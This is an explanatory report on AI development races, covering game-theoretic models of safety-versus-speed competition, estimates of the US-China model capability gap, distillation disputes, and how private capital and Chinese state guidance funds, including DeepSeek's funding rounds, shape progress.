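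Customers often can't judge how safe an AI model is. Askell and colleagues point out that airline passengers can't evaluate aviation software, and that buyers will have similar trouble with complex AI models. If they can't tell a safe model from a dangerous one, they won't pay more for the safe one. The company selling the model may not know how safe it is either.

Even well-informed customers have little reason to pay for protecting other people. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault, which could have injured pedestrians as well as the people who had chosen the car. AI could harm far more people who never bought it. Kolt (2024) argues that developers have limited reason to prevent harms spread across society, such as manipulated information or weakened political institutions, because they do not bear the cost.

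Lawsuits could make companies pay for some of this harm. An analysis in Lawfare concludes that the threat of damages can push frontier developers towards safer practice, but it treats liability as secondary and favours administrative regulation if only one of the two can be used. Liability is weaker against the worst risks, because a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

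Rivalry may improve the kinds of safety that buyers notice. A bank choosing between two models will care about errors and leaks of customer data, so developers will compete to reduce both. The bank has much less reason to care whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI, and leaves out customers. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so any increase in safety lowers the score by the same amount. The team with the highest score builds its AI first and wins. The winner's system is safe with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

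Each team's payoff depends on how the race ends:

- 1 if it wins and its system is safe
- 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's system is safe
- 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it

The variable e measures enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 regards a rival's safe success as no better than a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities. Suppose the leader chooses safety level s. The laggard can overtake only by being so much less careful that it makes up the whole lead, which means choosing a safety level just below s − lead. If it does this it wins, and its system is safe with a probability of about s − lead, so that is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e) × s. Overtaking is the better choice when

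s − lead > (1 − e) × s

which simplifies to s > lead/e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of s = lead/e, capped at 1. If it chose a higher level, the laggard would overtake it and win with an even more dangerous system, while a lower level would add risk the leader doesn't need to take to win.

With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the lead is only 0.1, the chance rises to 90%. With e = 0.5 and a lead of 0.3, the leader can choose 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. To win, the laggard would have to cut its own safety to 0.3, for an expected payoff of 0.3. It gets the same payoff (0.5 × 0.6) by letting the leader win, so it gains nothing by overtaking.

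These results partly support the case for getting ahead, since a bigger lead means a safer winner. But the lead in the formula is the gap in capability before either team gives up any speed for safety. Hiring better researchers therefore gives a country more room for caution, while skipping tests does not, because that lead comes from giving up caution.

Trying to get ahead can also make the rival more hostile. Suppose a country raises its lead from 0.2 to 0.3 by methods that push enmity up from 0.5 to 1. In the model, the leader's safety level falls from 0.4 to 0.3, so the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 70% despite the bigger lead. Both teams in the model want the same things and would be equally careful with the same lead, so someone who wants a particular country to win because it is more careful needs separate evidence that it is.

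### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the average risk when each team's capability is random, between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means capability matters more than corner-cutting. The table applies their formulas with e = 1 and μ = 2, where the largest possible gap in capability is twice what a team can gain by dropping every precaution.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
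|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. When teams know nothing about capabilities, each of five teams has a one-in-five chance of winning, so the extra danger from a reckless choice will probably never matter to it, but the extra speed might help it win. When teams know everyone's capabilities, adding more is likely to narrow the gap between the best two. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues with a similar result, in which splitting an industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

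The one exception is that adding teams can lower the chance of disaster when each team knows only its own capability. In that case the weak teams take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With e = 0.5 and μ = 4, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

More surprisingly, teams are always safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. When enmity is high, knowing every team's capability tends to be more dangerous than knowing only their own, because a leader that sees a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. When enmity is low and skill matters little, knowing every team's capability can be safer.

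This is a problem for AI because developers advertise their test scores and the public can follow the rankings. But the model covers only information about who is ahead, so it is not a reason to hide the results of safety tests, which customers and regulators need in order to reward or require caution.

### What later models change

In the 2013 model, the team with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the outcome. They call a race decisive if a small advantage in performance makes victory much more likely. On their scale, a team with a performance advantage of 0.1 has a 62% chance of winning when decisiveness is 5 and 73% when it is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting corners is more likely to change who wins.

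Luck also weakens the finding about information. In the paper's main example, making capabilities public is more dangerous than keeping them private only when decisiveness is above about 6. Below that, openness makes the race safer, since a state that can see it is far behind may give up instead of gambling. The paper illustrates this with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal, and the United States, believing it was far behind, rushed to build more missiles. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. The paper's historical cases show that the mechanism is plausible, but they were chosen as illustrations and do not test the model.

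Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that if democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do, a democracy racing an autocracy chooses less safety than it would against another democracy, because its rival is less careful. This result depends on an assumption about the two kinds of government, so it isn't evidence of whether American and Chinese developers actually differ in that way.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which states can wait until they understand a technology better before using it. A close race is sometimes safer than an unequal one. A laggard far behind a moderately hostile rival holds back, since it has little chance of winning even if it gambles on a technology it barely understands. A very hostile laggard that is fairly close will take that gamble, because it is its best chance of winning. It becomes more careful if it catches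 up enough to compete with something safer. A lead could therefore be most dangerous when it is big enough to frighten a rival but too small to make it give up, which complicates the case for getting ahead.

They also found that safety research can backfire. For example, two rival states might both consider a weapon with a 25% chance of causing a disaster too dangerous to use. If engineers reduce the chance to 15% and one state then deploys it, the risk of disaster rises from zero to 15%. This applies only where the danger was deterring states from using the weapon. If they would have used it anyway, making it safer reduces the risk.

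A leader could also offer a laggard benefits for not racing. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being ahead are large, the size of the gap between the two determines whether such a pact can prevent a race.

Whether rules help is a separate question. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled developers that copy whichever strategy brings the largest gains. Ignoring safety makes a developer faster but may cause a setback that wipes out its gains. In an illustrative short race for a very large prize, unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast and the chance of a setback is 60%. The prize is worth 1 to safe developers and 1.5 to unsafe ones, because they finish sooner.

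Two careful developers share the prize and expect 0.5 each, while two careless ones expect 0.3 each. But a careless developer facing a careful one wins outright and expects 0.6, leaving the careful one with nothing. Each developer therefore does better by being careless, whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if they had been careful. A rule requiring care can help in such cases.

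In the model, when the chance of a setback is above 78%, developers lose so much by being careless that they choose safety without a rule. Below 33%, two careless developers do better than two careful ones, so a rule requiring safety makes developers worse off. Regulation improves matters only between those figures. In long races, where income along the way matters more than the final prize, careful developers tend to do well, and when the risk is low, encouraging them to take more chances gives better results.

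These percentages should not guide policy directly. They depend on the assumed gain in speed. If that gain rises from 1.5 to 2, the range in which rules help becomes 50% to 83%. "Better off" also refers to the average payoff of the developers in the race. If an accident also harms bystanders, rules are worth having at lower levels of risk.

Rival firms may be able to restrain themselves without rules. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change speed at any time. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, it risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Suppose safety research moves at 60% of the firms' top speed, and both firms' profits grow by 10% a year if they race together. Slowing to the pace of safety research would cut that growth by four percentage points, so the firms do better to slow down together if racing carries a risk of disaster of more than about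 4% a year.

When the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome, because each firm might still gain by pulling ahead on its own. At intermediate levels, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other, and at high levels only restraint can. Faster progress in safety research makes restraint easier to sustain. Secrecy makes it harder, since a firm with a hidden AI model can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Openness about capabilities helps here because firms can respond to what they see. It was often dangerous in the 2013 model, where firms chose once and could not change their minds.

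There is a little evidence from real people. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes a game of at least five rounds, played in pairs. In each round a player could move one step safely, or move 1.5 steps and earn more but add to the chance of a setback at the end. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no difference. People's general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either.

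The opponent's last move did matter, and an unsafe one raised the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round by 80% to 90%. The finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played safe, falling behind made unsafe choices more likely, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Among players who had just made an unsafe move, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. These results also came from a search through the data after the original predictions had failed, so another experiment should test them. Players in a short game also have no customers, regulators or safety staff to answer to.

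### Which assumptions fit AI

The assumption that safety always slows development fits some AI precautions better than others. Trials with human participants and repeated tests do delay a release. But training a model to follow instructions reliably can make it both safer and more useful, and automated tests can run while engineers do other work. Developers don't need a rule to make them take precautions that improve the product. The race model applies to the rest, such as delaying a launch to check for a rare danger or refusing requests from paying customers.

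Several companies sell frontier models, and open models follow a few months behind, so the assumption that the winner takes everything has not held so far. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that AI might have no first-mover advantage, since later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If coming second costs a company only some sales, it has less reason to take risks. But competition without a final winner still rewards speed, especially when the leaders are close together.

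The market could become more like the model if AI systems start to do most of the work of improving AI. A small lead might then grow until nobody could catch up, which would make coming first enormously valuable. Rendall and colleagues take this possibility seriously, though they note that sceptics expect procurement, production and everyday use to slow this process. Much of the disagreement about rivalry depends on whether people expect a runaway lead. Those who do have good reason to fear a race like the one in the 2013 model. Expecting years of close competition instead gives people more reason to trust in reputation and repeated dealings.

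The 2013 model also counts only the winner's precautions, but every developer that releases a powerful AI system can cause harm. If five developers each release a system with a 5% chance of a serious accident, and the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is about 23%. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that in their model of states, everyone becomes less careful when the loser's precautions matter too, because each side gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. This seriously weakens the case for getting ahead, because being first and careful does not protect a country from someone else's careless release six months later, unless the leader can use those months to prevent that release or build defences.

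Finally, developers within a country compete with one another. Suppose the best American developer is 0.3 ahead of the best Chinese one but only 0.1 ahead of its closest American rival. If it cares equally about losing to either, its safety level in the model is 0.1, the same as it would be without the national lead. The national lead could allow more caution only if something stopped the American companies from racing one another, such as an agreement between them or a rule that binds them all.

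## Does more private capital bring faster progress?

Investors put about 23 times as much private money into AI in the United States as in China in 2025, yet the best American models lead the best Chinese ones by only a few months on most tests. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives the totals as $285.9 billion and $12.4 billion. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones for 2025. That is about $5.7 billion of private investment per American model and $0.4 billion per Chinese one.

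Neither count is a good measure of spending or progress on frontier models, so they don't show that most of the American money was wasted. Chinese developers may also be close to American ones partly because American investors paid for discoveries that developers in both countries now use.

### What the two counts leave out

The investment totals count only money that outside investors put into private companies. They exclude what large firms spend from their own revenue. Google and Alibaba, which together released 23 of the notable models, can pay for a lot of research that way. The totals also exclude Chinese guidance funds and other state investment vehicles, so the Chinese figure "likely understates" actual spending, as The Next Web notes.

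AI developers can also raise money on the stock market. Z.ai, a Beijing developer founded by researchers from Tsinghua University, listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. According to *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, the company was worth $7 billion at its listing and $65 billion by July, and its 2025 revenue was $105 million. A company whose value rises that much can raise a lot of money by selling new shares.

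The investment totals also include companies that only build products on other firms' models. Nobody outside the industry knows the ratio for frontier training alone. It could be well below 23 to 1 and still leave Chinese developers with far less money.

The count of notable models is also inexact. Epoch AI picks them by hand, based on criteria such as a record score or many citations. A model counts for a country if at least one author of its paper works there, so some models count for more than one country. The number of notable models released fell in every major region in 2025 while the computing power used in training kept growing, so fewer releases don't mean slower progress.

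Private capital is also concentrated. OpenAI and Google together released 31 notable models in 2025. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes three leading developers in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China. In the market-led view, private capital speeds up progress by paying for many attempts, but China may be making more separate attempts at the frontier with less private money.

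### What a 2.7% gap means

Stanford HAI's statement that the gap between American and Chinese models has "effectively closed" is based largely on Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those in chess. In March 2026 the highest-rated American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points, which was 39 points (2.7%) higher than the 1,464 of the highest-rated Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview.

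This percentage means very little, because the scale has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the gap would shrink to 1.6% without a single vote changing. The difference in points is more useful because it predicts how often people will prefer the leader:

expected share of votes = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

For a difference of 39 points, the term 10^(−39/400) is about 0.80, and 1/1.80 is 0.56, so the American model should win about 56% of its votes against the Chinese one, leaving ties aside. In February 2025, DeepSeek's R1 trailed the American leader by five points, which gave the American model an expected share of just under 51%. The American lead on this measure grew slightly over the next 13 months.

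Even 56% may understate the difference on difficult work, because many Arena prompts are easy enough for both models to answer well. In CAISI's tests, the gap between Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview varied greatly by task. On one set of high school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Mythos Preview 99.5%. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview 80%.

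Developers can also tune their models for Arena. Stanford HAI cites Singh and colleagues, who found that training on Arena-style data improves results on tests derived from Arena. Other estimates of the US-China gap are just as hard to interpret. In *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), the state newspaper China Daily cites Bloomberg Intelligence estimates of 15% early in 2026, 9% in May and about 3% after a DeepSeek release in September. Stanford HAI's figure was already 2.7% in March, so the two sets of figures clearly measure different things.

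### How far behind China is at the end of 2026

The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines many benchmarks into one score. In October 2026 it gave Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro 55 points (Willison, 2026, *111 posts tagged "ai-in-china"*). Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, and the best models from OpenAI and Google had 53. In November Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65, which widened Anthropic's lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro from three points to ten.

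The gap between American and Chinese models can be estimated in months by finding how long ago an American model could do what a Chinese model does now. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found that it trailed the US frontier by eight months (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). In July, CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025 and matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February in cyberattack skills.

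Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (quoted in Import AI, 2026). In September, Anthropic's testers reported that GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4% of trials, while Mythos Preview, about five months older, had done so in 6%. Earlier models such as GLM-5.2 never did.

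| Tests | Chinese models | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, combined index, 2023 to 2025 | The best at each date | 7 months on average |
| CAISI, overall, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, overall, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, cyber, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, narrow cyber tasks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
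| Anthropic, software exploits, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | About 5 months, with slightly weaker results |

The estimates differ partly because a model can be good at one thing and weak at another. Kimi K3, released in July, beat the newest American models at building the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that it had overturned the common belief that China lags by six to eight months, as reported in Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed the model well below the American frontier on cyber tasks.

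The estimated lag also depends on how it is measured. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were 8 points behind the best closed ones on its index in early 2026. At the usual pace of 14 points a year, that is almost seven months of progress, but Epoch AI puts the lag at four months. Both figures can be right if closed models had recently been improving faster than usual, because they would then have passed the open models' level more recently.

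The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI's confidence interval for DeepSeek-V3.2, a model from December 2025, runs from 141 to 147, a range equal to about five months of progress at the frontier.

Most of these comparisons use release dates, so the lag is smallest on the day a Chinese model comes out and grows until the next one. Zhang Yaqin, a Tsinghua University dean quoted in China Daily, puts the lag at two to three months, but most of the independent tests suggest four to eight.

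### Why being second is cheaper

A follower can skip many of the leader's failed experiments. OpenAI did not publish exactly how it had trained its first two reasoning models, but their release showed that the approach worked. DeepSeek's R1 followed four months later and scored higher on Epoch AI's index than o1-mini, one of those first two models. DeepSeek then published its training method, which used no labelled examples and was cheaper to run. American developers can therefore learn from Chinese developers too. Stanford HAI reports that China's share of the 100 most-cited AI papers rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024.

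Limits on advanced chips have also pushed Chinese developers to use computing power more efficiently. Chan told Congress that efficiency was much more central to their research than to American developers' research, largely out of necessity. One common technique, called mixture of experts, divides a model into parts and uses only some of them for each piece of text. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters but uses about 40 billion, or 5%, at a time. American developers use the technique as well, so it doesn't by itself explain why China is close to the United States.

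Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 arithmetic operations to train. Its estimate for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released four months earlier, is roughly 120 times as high, though Epoch AI calls that figure speculative. Grok 4 scored 147 on the index and Kimi K2 Thinking 145, and their confidence intervals overlap. Moonshot AI trained its model later, when more methods were known, so xAI's extra computing power may have added more than two points.

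Matching an earlier model's performance keeps getting cheaper. According to Willison, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, which can run on a good laptop, came within one point of GLM-5.2 on Artificial Analysis' index in August 2026. GLM-5.2 was only two months old and had 28 times as many parameters. A country willing to stay a few months behind therefore needs much less money than one trying to lead.

### How much distillation explains

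Distillation makes it even cheaper to follow the leading developers, because a developer can ask a stronger model only about the skill it wants to copy, such as finding bugs in code, and train only on the good answers. CNAS (2026) notes that companies also have legitimate uses for distillation, such as making small versions of their own models, and that OpenAI sells tools for it. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that distillation is now a common way to make training data.

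The dispute is about developers who distill other companies' models in secret and against the owners' terms. Anthropic has reported campaigns by at least three large Chinese developers, which used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, according to America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* reports that an April 2026 White House memo also alleged the use of tens of thousands of proxy accounts.

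In a joint report in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China went further, attributing much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. They said federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the models' answers.

The committees are not neutral, because a finding of theft helps their chairmen's case. Both chairmen are Republicans who want the United States to build its own cheap open-weight models and keep Chinese ones out of federal contracts. The title of the announcement, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026), reflects their approach. The committees requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding company Anysphere, which use Chinese models but would not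 know much about how they were trained. The committees relied for that information on federal agencies and on American developers, who compete with the companies they accuse. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes no reply from the Chinese developers.

Large-scale secret distillation seems likely, since several American companies and the US government have reported it. Its effect on the gap is much less certain. If each of the 16 million exchanges had 2,000 tokens (pieces of words), the total would be 32 billion, about a thousandth of the tens of trillions that leading models train on. But a small amount of well-chosen data can matter a lot in post-training, so the volume alone can't show how much distillation helped.

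Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, doubts that distillation is the main explanation. In the newsletter's *GLM-5.3*, Lambert attributes that model's improvement mainly to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Z.ai needed many practice tasks and the computers to run them, and it could not get either just by copying answers. Lambert also reports, as the committees found, that American data companies are selling training material to Chinese developers. If so, some of what American investors paid to develop is reaching China through ordinary sales.

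The more Chinese developers depend on American models, the worse the gap between the two countries is as a measure of the effect of capital. If American investment doubled the speed of progress at the frontier and Chinese developers copied each advance six months later, both countries would progress twice as fast and the lag would still be six months.

### What the extra money buys

Training and running frontier models takes enormous numbers of chips. Stanford HAI reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and that the United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country. The number of data centres doesn't measure how many chips they hold, but American models also appear to use more computing power in training. A developer with more chips can test many ideas on a small scale before committing to an expensive training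 run, while still serving its customers.

Chinese experts also describe the shortage. Yu Xiaohui, former head of a state research academy, told China Daily that Chinese chips often use different software systems, so developers spend extra time adapting their models. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor, said China still had to catch up in high-end chips and original breakthroughs. These admissions carry some weight because they appear in a state newspaper under a headline about China catching up.

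Money also pays for models that the public can't use. Lambert thinks it very likely that OpenAI and Anthropic have far better models internally than Z.ai or Moonshot AI. Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while the American companies tend to take months. If so, public rankings understate the American lead.

CAISI's results give some idea of the size of this effect. On a test of attacks on Google's Chrome browser, GPT-5.5, the best publicly available American model it tested, scored 19 points higher than GLM-5.2. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release, scored 36 points higher than GLM-5.2. But Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 by only two points on the program-rewriting test, so withheld models don't always widen the lead by much. Chinese developers may also be holding models back. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*,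 Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, called it "arrogant and foolish" to assume they aren't.

Money is not enough by itself. Meta is one of the richest technology companies, but its best model scored 1,335 points on Arena in March 2026, compared with 1,424 for DeepSeek's. By the formula above, people would have preferred DeepSeek's model about 63% of the time. Stanford HAI links Meta's position to a slowdown in its releases.

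### Nervous investors and fewer arrivals

Investors can stop providing money. In January 2025 the release of DeepSeek's R1 temporarily cut the value of large American technology companies by more than $1 trillion, because investors feared that cheaper training would hurt the leaders' business. Shares fell sharply again in the autumn of 2026. A leading index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), reported that investors were worried about financing and about the returns on AI spending.

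A fall in share prices makes it harder for a company to raise its next round, though it keeps the money it has already raised. Developers that rely on outside investors are more exposed than Google, which can use its profits. Chinese developers are exposed too. Lambert notes that Z.ai's benchmark scores directly affect its share price, and that it needs good scores to keep raising money. It is too early to tell whether the autumn drops in share prices will slow any developer's training.

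The supply of researchers also limits what capital can do. According to Stanford HAI, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, and the decline has sped up, with an 80% drop in the last year alone. For every 100 who moved in 2017, about 55 moved the year before last and 11 moved last year. If the decline continues, American companies will compete for a pool of researchers that grows more slowly, and some of the extra money will go into higher salaries instead of more research.

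### What would settle the question

A lasting fall in private funding would be a good test. If developers that rely on outside investors slowed down while Google and others with large profits did not, that would be strong evidence that investors' money had been speeding up progress. If the most advanced models kept improving at the same pace after companies cut their spending, then the last few hundred billion dollars probably added little to progress.

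Stricter controls on distillation would test how much Chinese developers depend on American models. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says Chinese models may lag by up to nine months, but lists both export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation among the causes. To separate their effects, researchers would need a period in which distillation became harder while China's supply of chips stayed the same.

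Better measurement would also help. Evaluators would have to compare models by the date their training ended and include unreleased ones. US officials can already examine some American models before release, but not Chinese ones. Researchers would also need to know how much each developer spent on training and experiments, which is getting harder to find out because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the size or training time of several of their largest models.

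## What state money and state direction achieve

Chinese public funds have invested in thousands of AI firms, many of them in places private investors neglect, and those firms have grown quickly. It is much less clear that public money has improved the best Chinese models. DeepSeek, whose R1 model alarmed American investors in 2025, took no outside money until mid-2026.

### How a guidance fund works

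Suppose a Chinese city wants a 10 billion yuan fund (about $1.5 billion) for AI and robotics. It puts in part of the money from its budget and asks other investors for the rest, which officials call "social capital". This includes money from state-owned companies and state banks, not only from private investors, according to a translator's note to the *Guiding Opinions of the General Office of the State Council* (2025), the Chinese cabinet's rules for these funds.

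Sources differ on how much of a guidance fund's money comes directly from the government. The Wikipedia article *China Government Guidance Fund* puts the share at 20% to 30%, while *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) says it is the majority. Even at the lower share, most of the money can be public. If a city puts 2.5 billion yuan into a 10 billion yuan fund, and a state bank and a state-owned carmaker add 5.5 billion, the fund is 80% public.

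A government agency usually makes the investment decisions and can veto deals that don't fit the city's plans. It may buy shares in firms directly, but Beraja and colleagues found that 73% of the money goes into other funds, whose managers pick firms or pass the money on again. A professional investor several steps away from the city government may therefore make the final choice, within rules on the firm's industry, location and age.

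A banker interviewed for KrASIA's *Beneath the bureaucracy* said that state-backed investors calculate jobs, taxes, local output and fixed assets as well as financial returns, and that many deals need approval at a meeting of senior officials. In 2009, for example, E-Town Capital, the investment company of a Beijing development zone, contributed 370,000 square metres of land towards a factory for the screen maker BOE. Suppliers followed, and the industrial park now employs about 20,000 people. E-Town had sold its stake by 2015 and recovered 5 billion yuan.

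To attract other investors, the city may promise to cover their losses. If the fund in the example lost 2 billion yuan under such a promise, the city would lose 80% of its own contribution, and the bank and the carmaker would lose nothing.

Losses can also damage careers. A manager who has to justify every loss of public money will avoid the risky firms that venture funds depend on. Chambers' *Alternative Funds 2025* (2025), a legal guide, says newer policies tolerate losses that result from reasonable business judgement. They also relax the requirement to invest locally.

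### How much money there is

Beraja and colleagues counted 1,863 government funds with $912 billion of capital across all sectors. Their data cover 2000 to 2023, with most of the investment in the last ten years. Caixin Global's *Balancing Safety Returns and Local Economic Benefits* (2025) puts the funds' combined official target higher, at more than 13 trillion yuan (about $1.8 trillion) by 2023.

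About $184 billion went to 9,623 AI firms, an average of $19 million each. The researchers defined "AI firm" broadly, searching company registrations for terms that included "big data", "robotics" and "automation". Much of this money had nothing to do with frontier models.

In December 2025 China added a national venture capital guidance fund, which Eesley describes as $138 billion that China is putting into strategic technology. That figure is the nearly 1 trillion yuan that the fund expects to attract from local governments and private investors over 20 years, according to IFR's *China to Invest 1 Trillion Yuan in Robotics and High-Tech Industries* (2025), a press release from a robotics trade body. The government capital behind the fund is 100 billion yuan, or $14.3 billion, according to Zhu's *China Launches CNY1 Trillion Venture Capital Guidance Fund to Back Hard Technology* (2025).

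Even the full trillion would come to only about $7 billion a year. The fund must put at least 70% of its money into very young firms, according to the news site iChongqing, so it is not meant to pay for frontier training runs.

### Which firms got public money, and how they did

Beraja and colleagues traced public money through up to four layers of funds to operating companies. They then compared the success of AI firms backed by public funds, private funds or neither, measured by the number of AI software products each firm had produced.

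Private funds in China cluster in the rich coastal provinces, and some poorer provinces have almost none. The distribution of government funds matches that of AI firms much more closely. This matters because restrictions on moving between regions keep some founders away from the cities where private investors work.

Government funds also backed less proven firms. At the time of investment, privately backed firms had produced about three times as much software as publicly backed ones. The publicly backed firms then grew faster, increasing their software output by about 500% by the end of 2023. This is evidence that officials do not simply give money to friends or to firms with no prospects.

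However, the growth rates make public funds look better than they should, because their firms started with lower output. For example, a publicly backed firm that goes from two products to 12 grows by 500%, while a privately backed firm that goes from six to 12 grows by only 100%. Privately backed firms still had higher total output in 2023. The product counts also don't measure the quality of the products.

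Of the 4,115 AI firms that received both government and private investment, about 71% got the government money first. Private investors were more likely to follow when a government fund had chosen the firm directly than when the money came through another fund, and the difference was largest for firms that had produced little software. Beraja and colleagues infer that investors treat the government's choice as information about a firm's prospects.

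That may be right, but government funds tend to invest earlier in a firm's life, so they would often come first even if private investors ignored them. Private investors may also follow because a firm with connections in local government can expect contracts, even if its technology is no better. The study is descriptive, so it can't show how the same firms would have done without public money. It concludes that more evidence is needed on whether the returns justify the cost.

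### Contracts and data

Governments can also help firms by buying from them. In a 2023 paper on Chinese facial recognition firms, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman compared police contracts that gave a supplier access to a lot of surveillance video with contracts that gave it little. Firms that won the contracts with more video later developed more commercial software. Since both groups had won police contracts, the difference suggests that the data helped, not just the income.

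Beraja and colleagues put Chinese government purchases of AI at $5.6 billion a year. Police data probably has a weaker effect on language models, because developers train them largely on text from other sources. The data also came from watching the public, a drawback that counts of software don't measure.

### DeepSeek took public money late

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek and funded it entirely through High-Flyer, a hedge fund Liang had also founded, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*. DeepSeek had no outside investors when it released V3 and R1, the models that made it famous, or when it released V4 in April 2026. State shareholders therefore didn't fund these models, though the company may have had other public help.

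DeepSeek raised about 51 billion yuan in June 2026. The South China Morning Post's *How DeepSeek's landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng's grip* reports that Liang was the largest investor, with about 20 billion yuan, although people had expected a state chip fund to lead the round. The internet company Tencent put in about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion. The National AI Industry Investment Fund, a state fund, contributed just under 1 billion, or 2% of the total.

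The terms favoured Liang. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reports that investors had to invest through a partnership that Liang managed, and that they got no votes and could not sell for five years. Only the national AI fund could invest directly and vote.

A second round in the autumn raised 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) and valued DeepSeek at 615.5 billion yuan. State investors supplied about 27% of the money, according to a report by The Information cited in 东方财富网's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). They included China Mobile, China Telecom and the insurer China Life. Investors in the second round's partnership have no votes either, according to 郑's *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (2026).

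川观新闻's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists the shareholders registered after 17 November:

| Registered shareholder | Stake | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Ningbo Cheng'en partnership | 49.70% | Appears to hold most of Liang's indirect stake |
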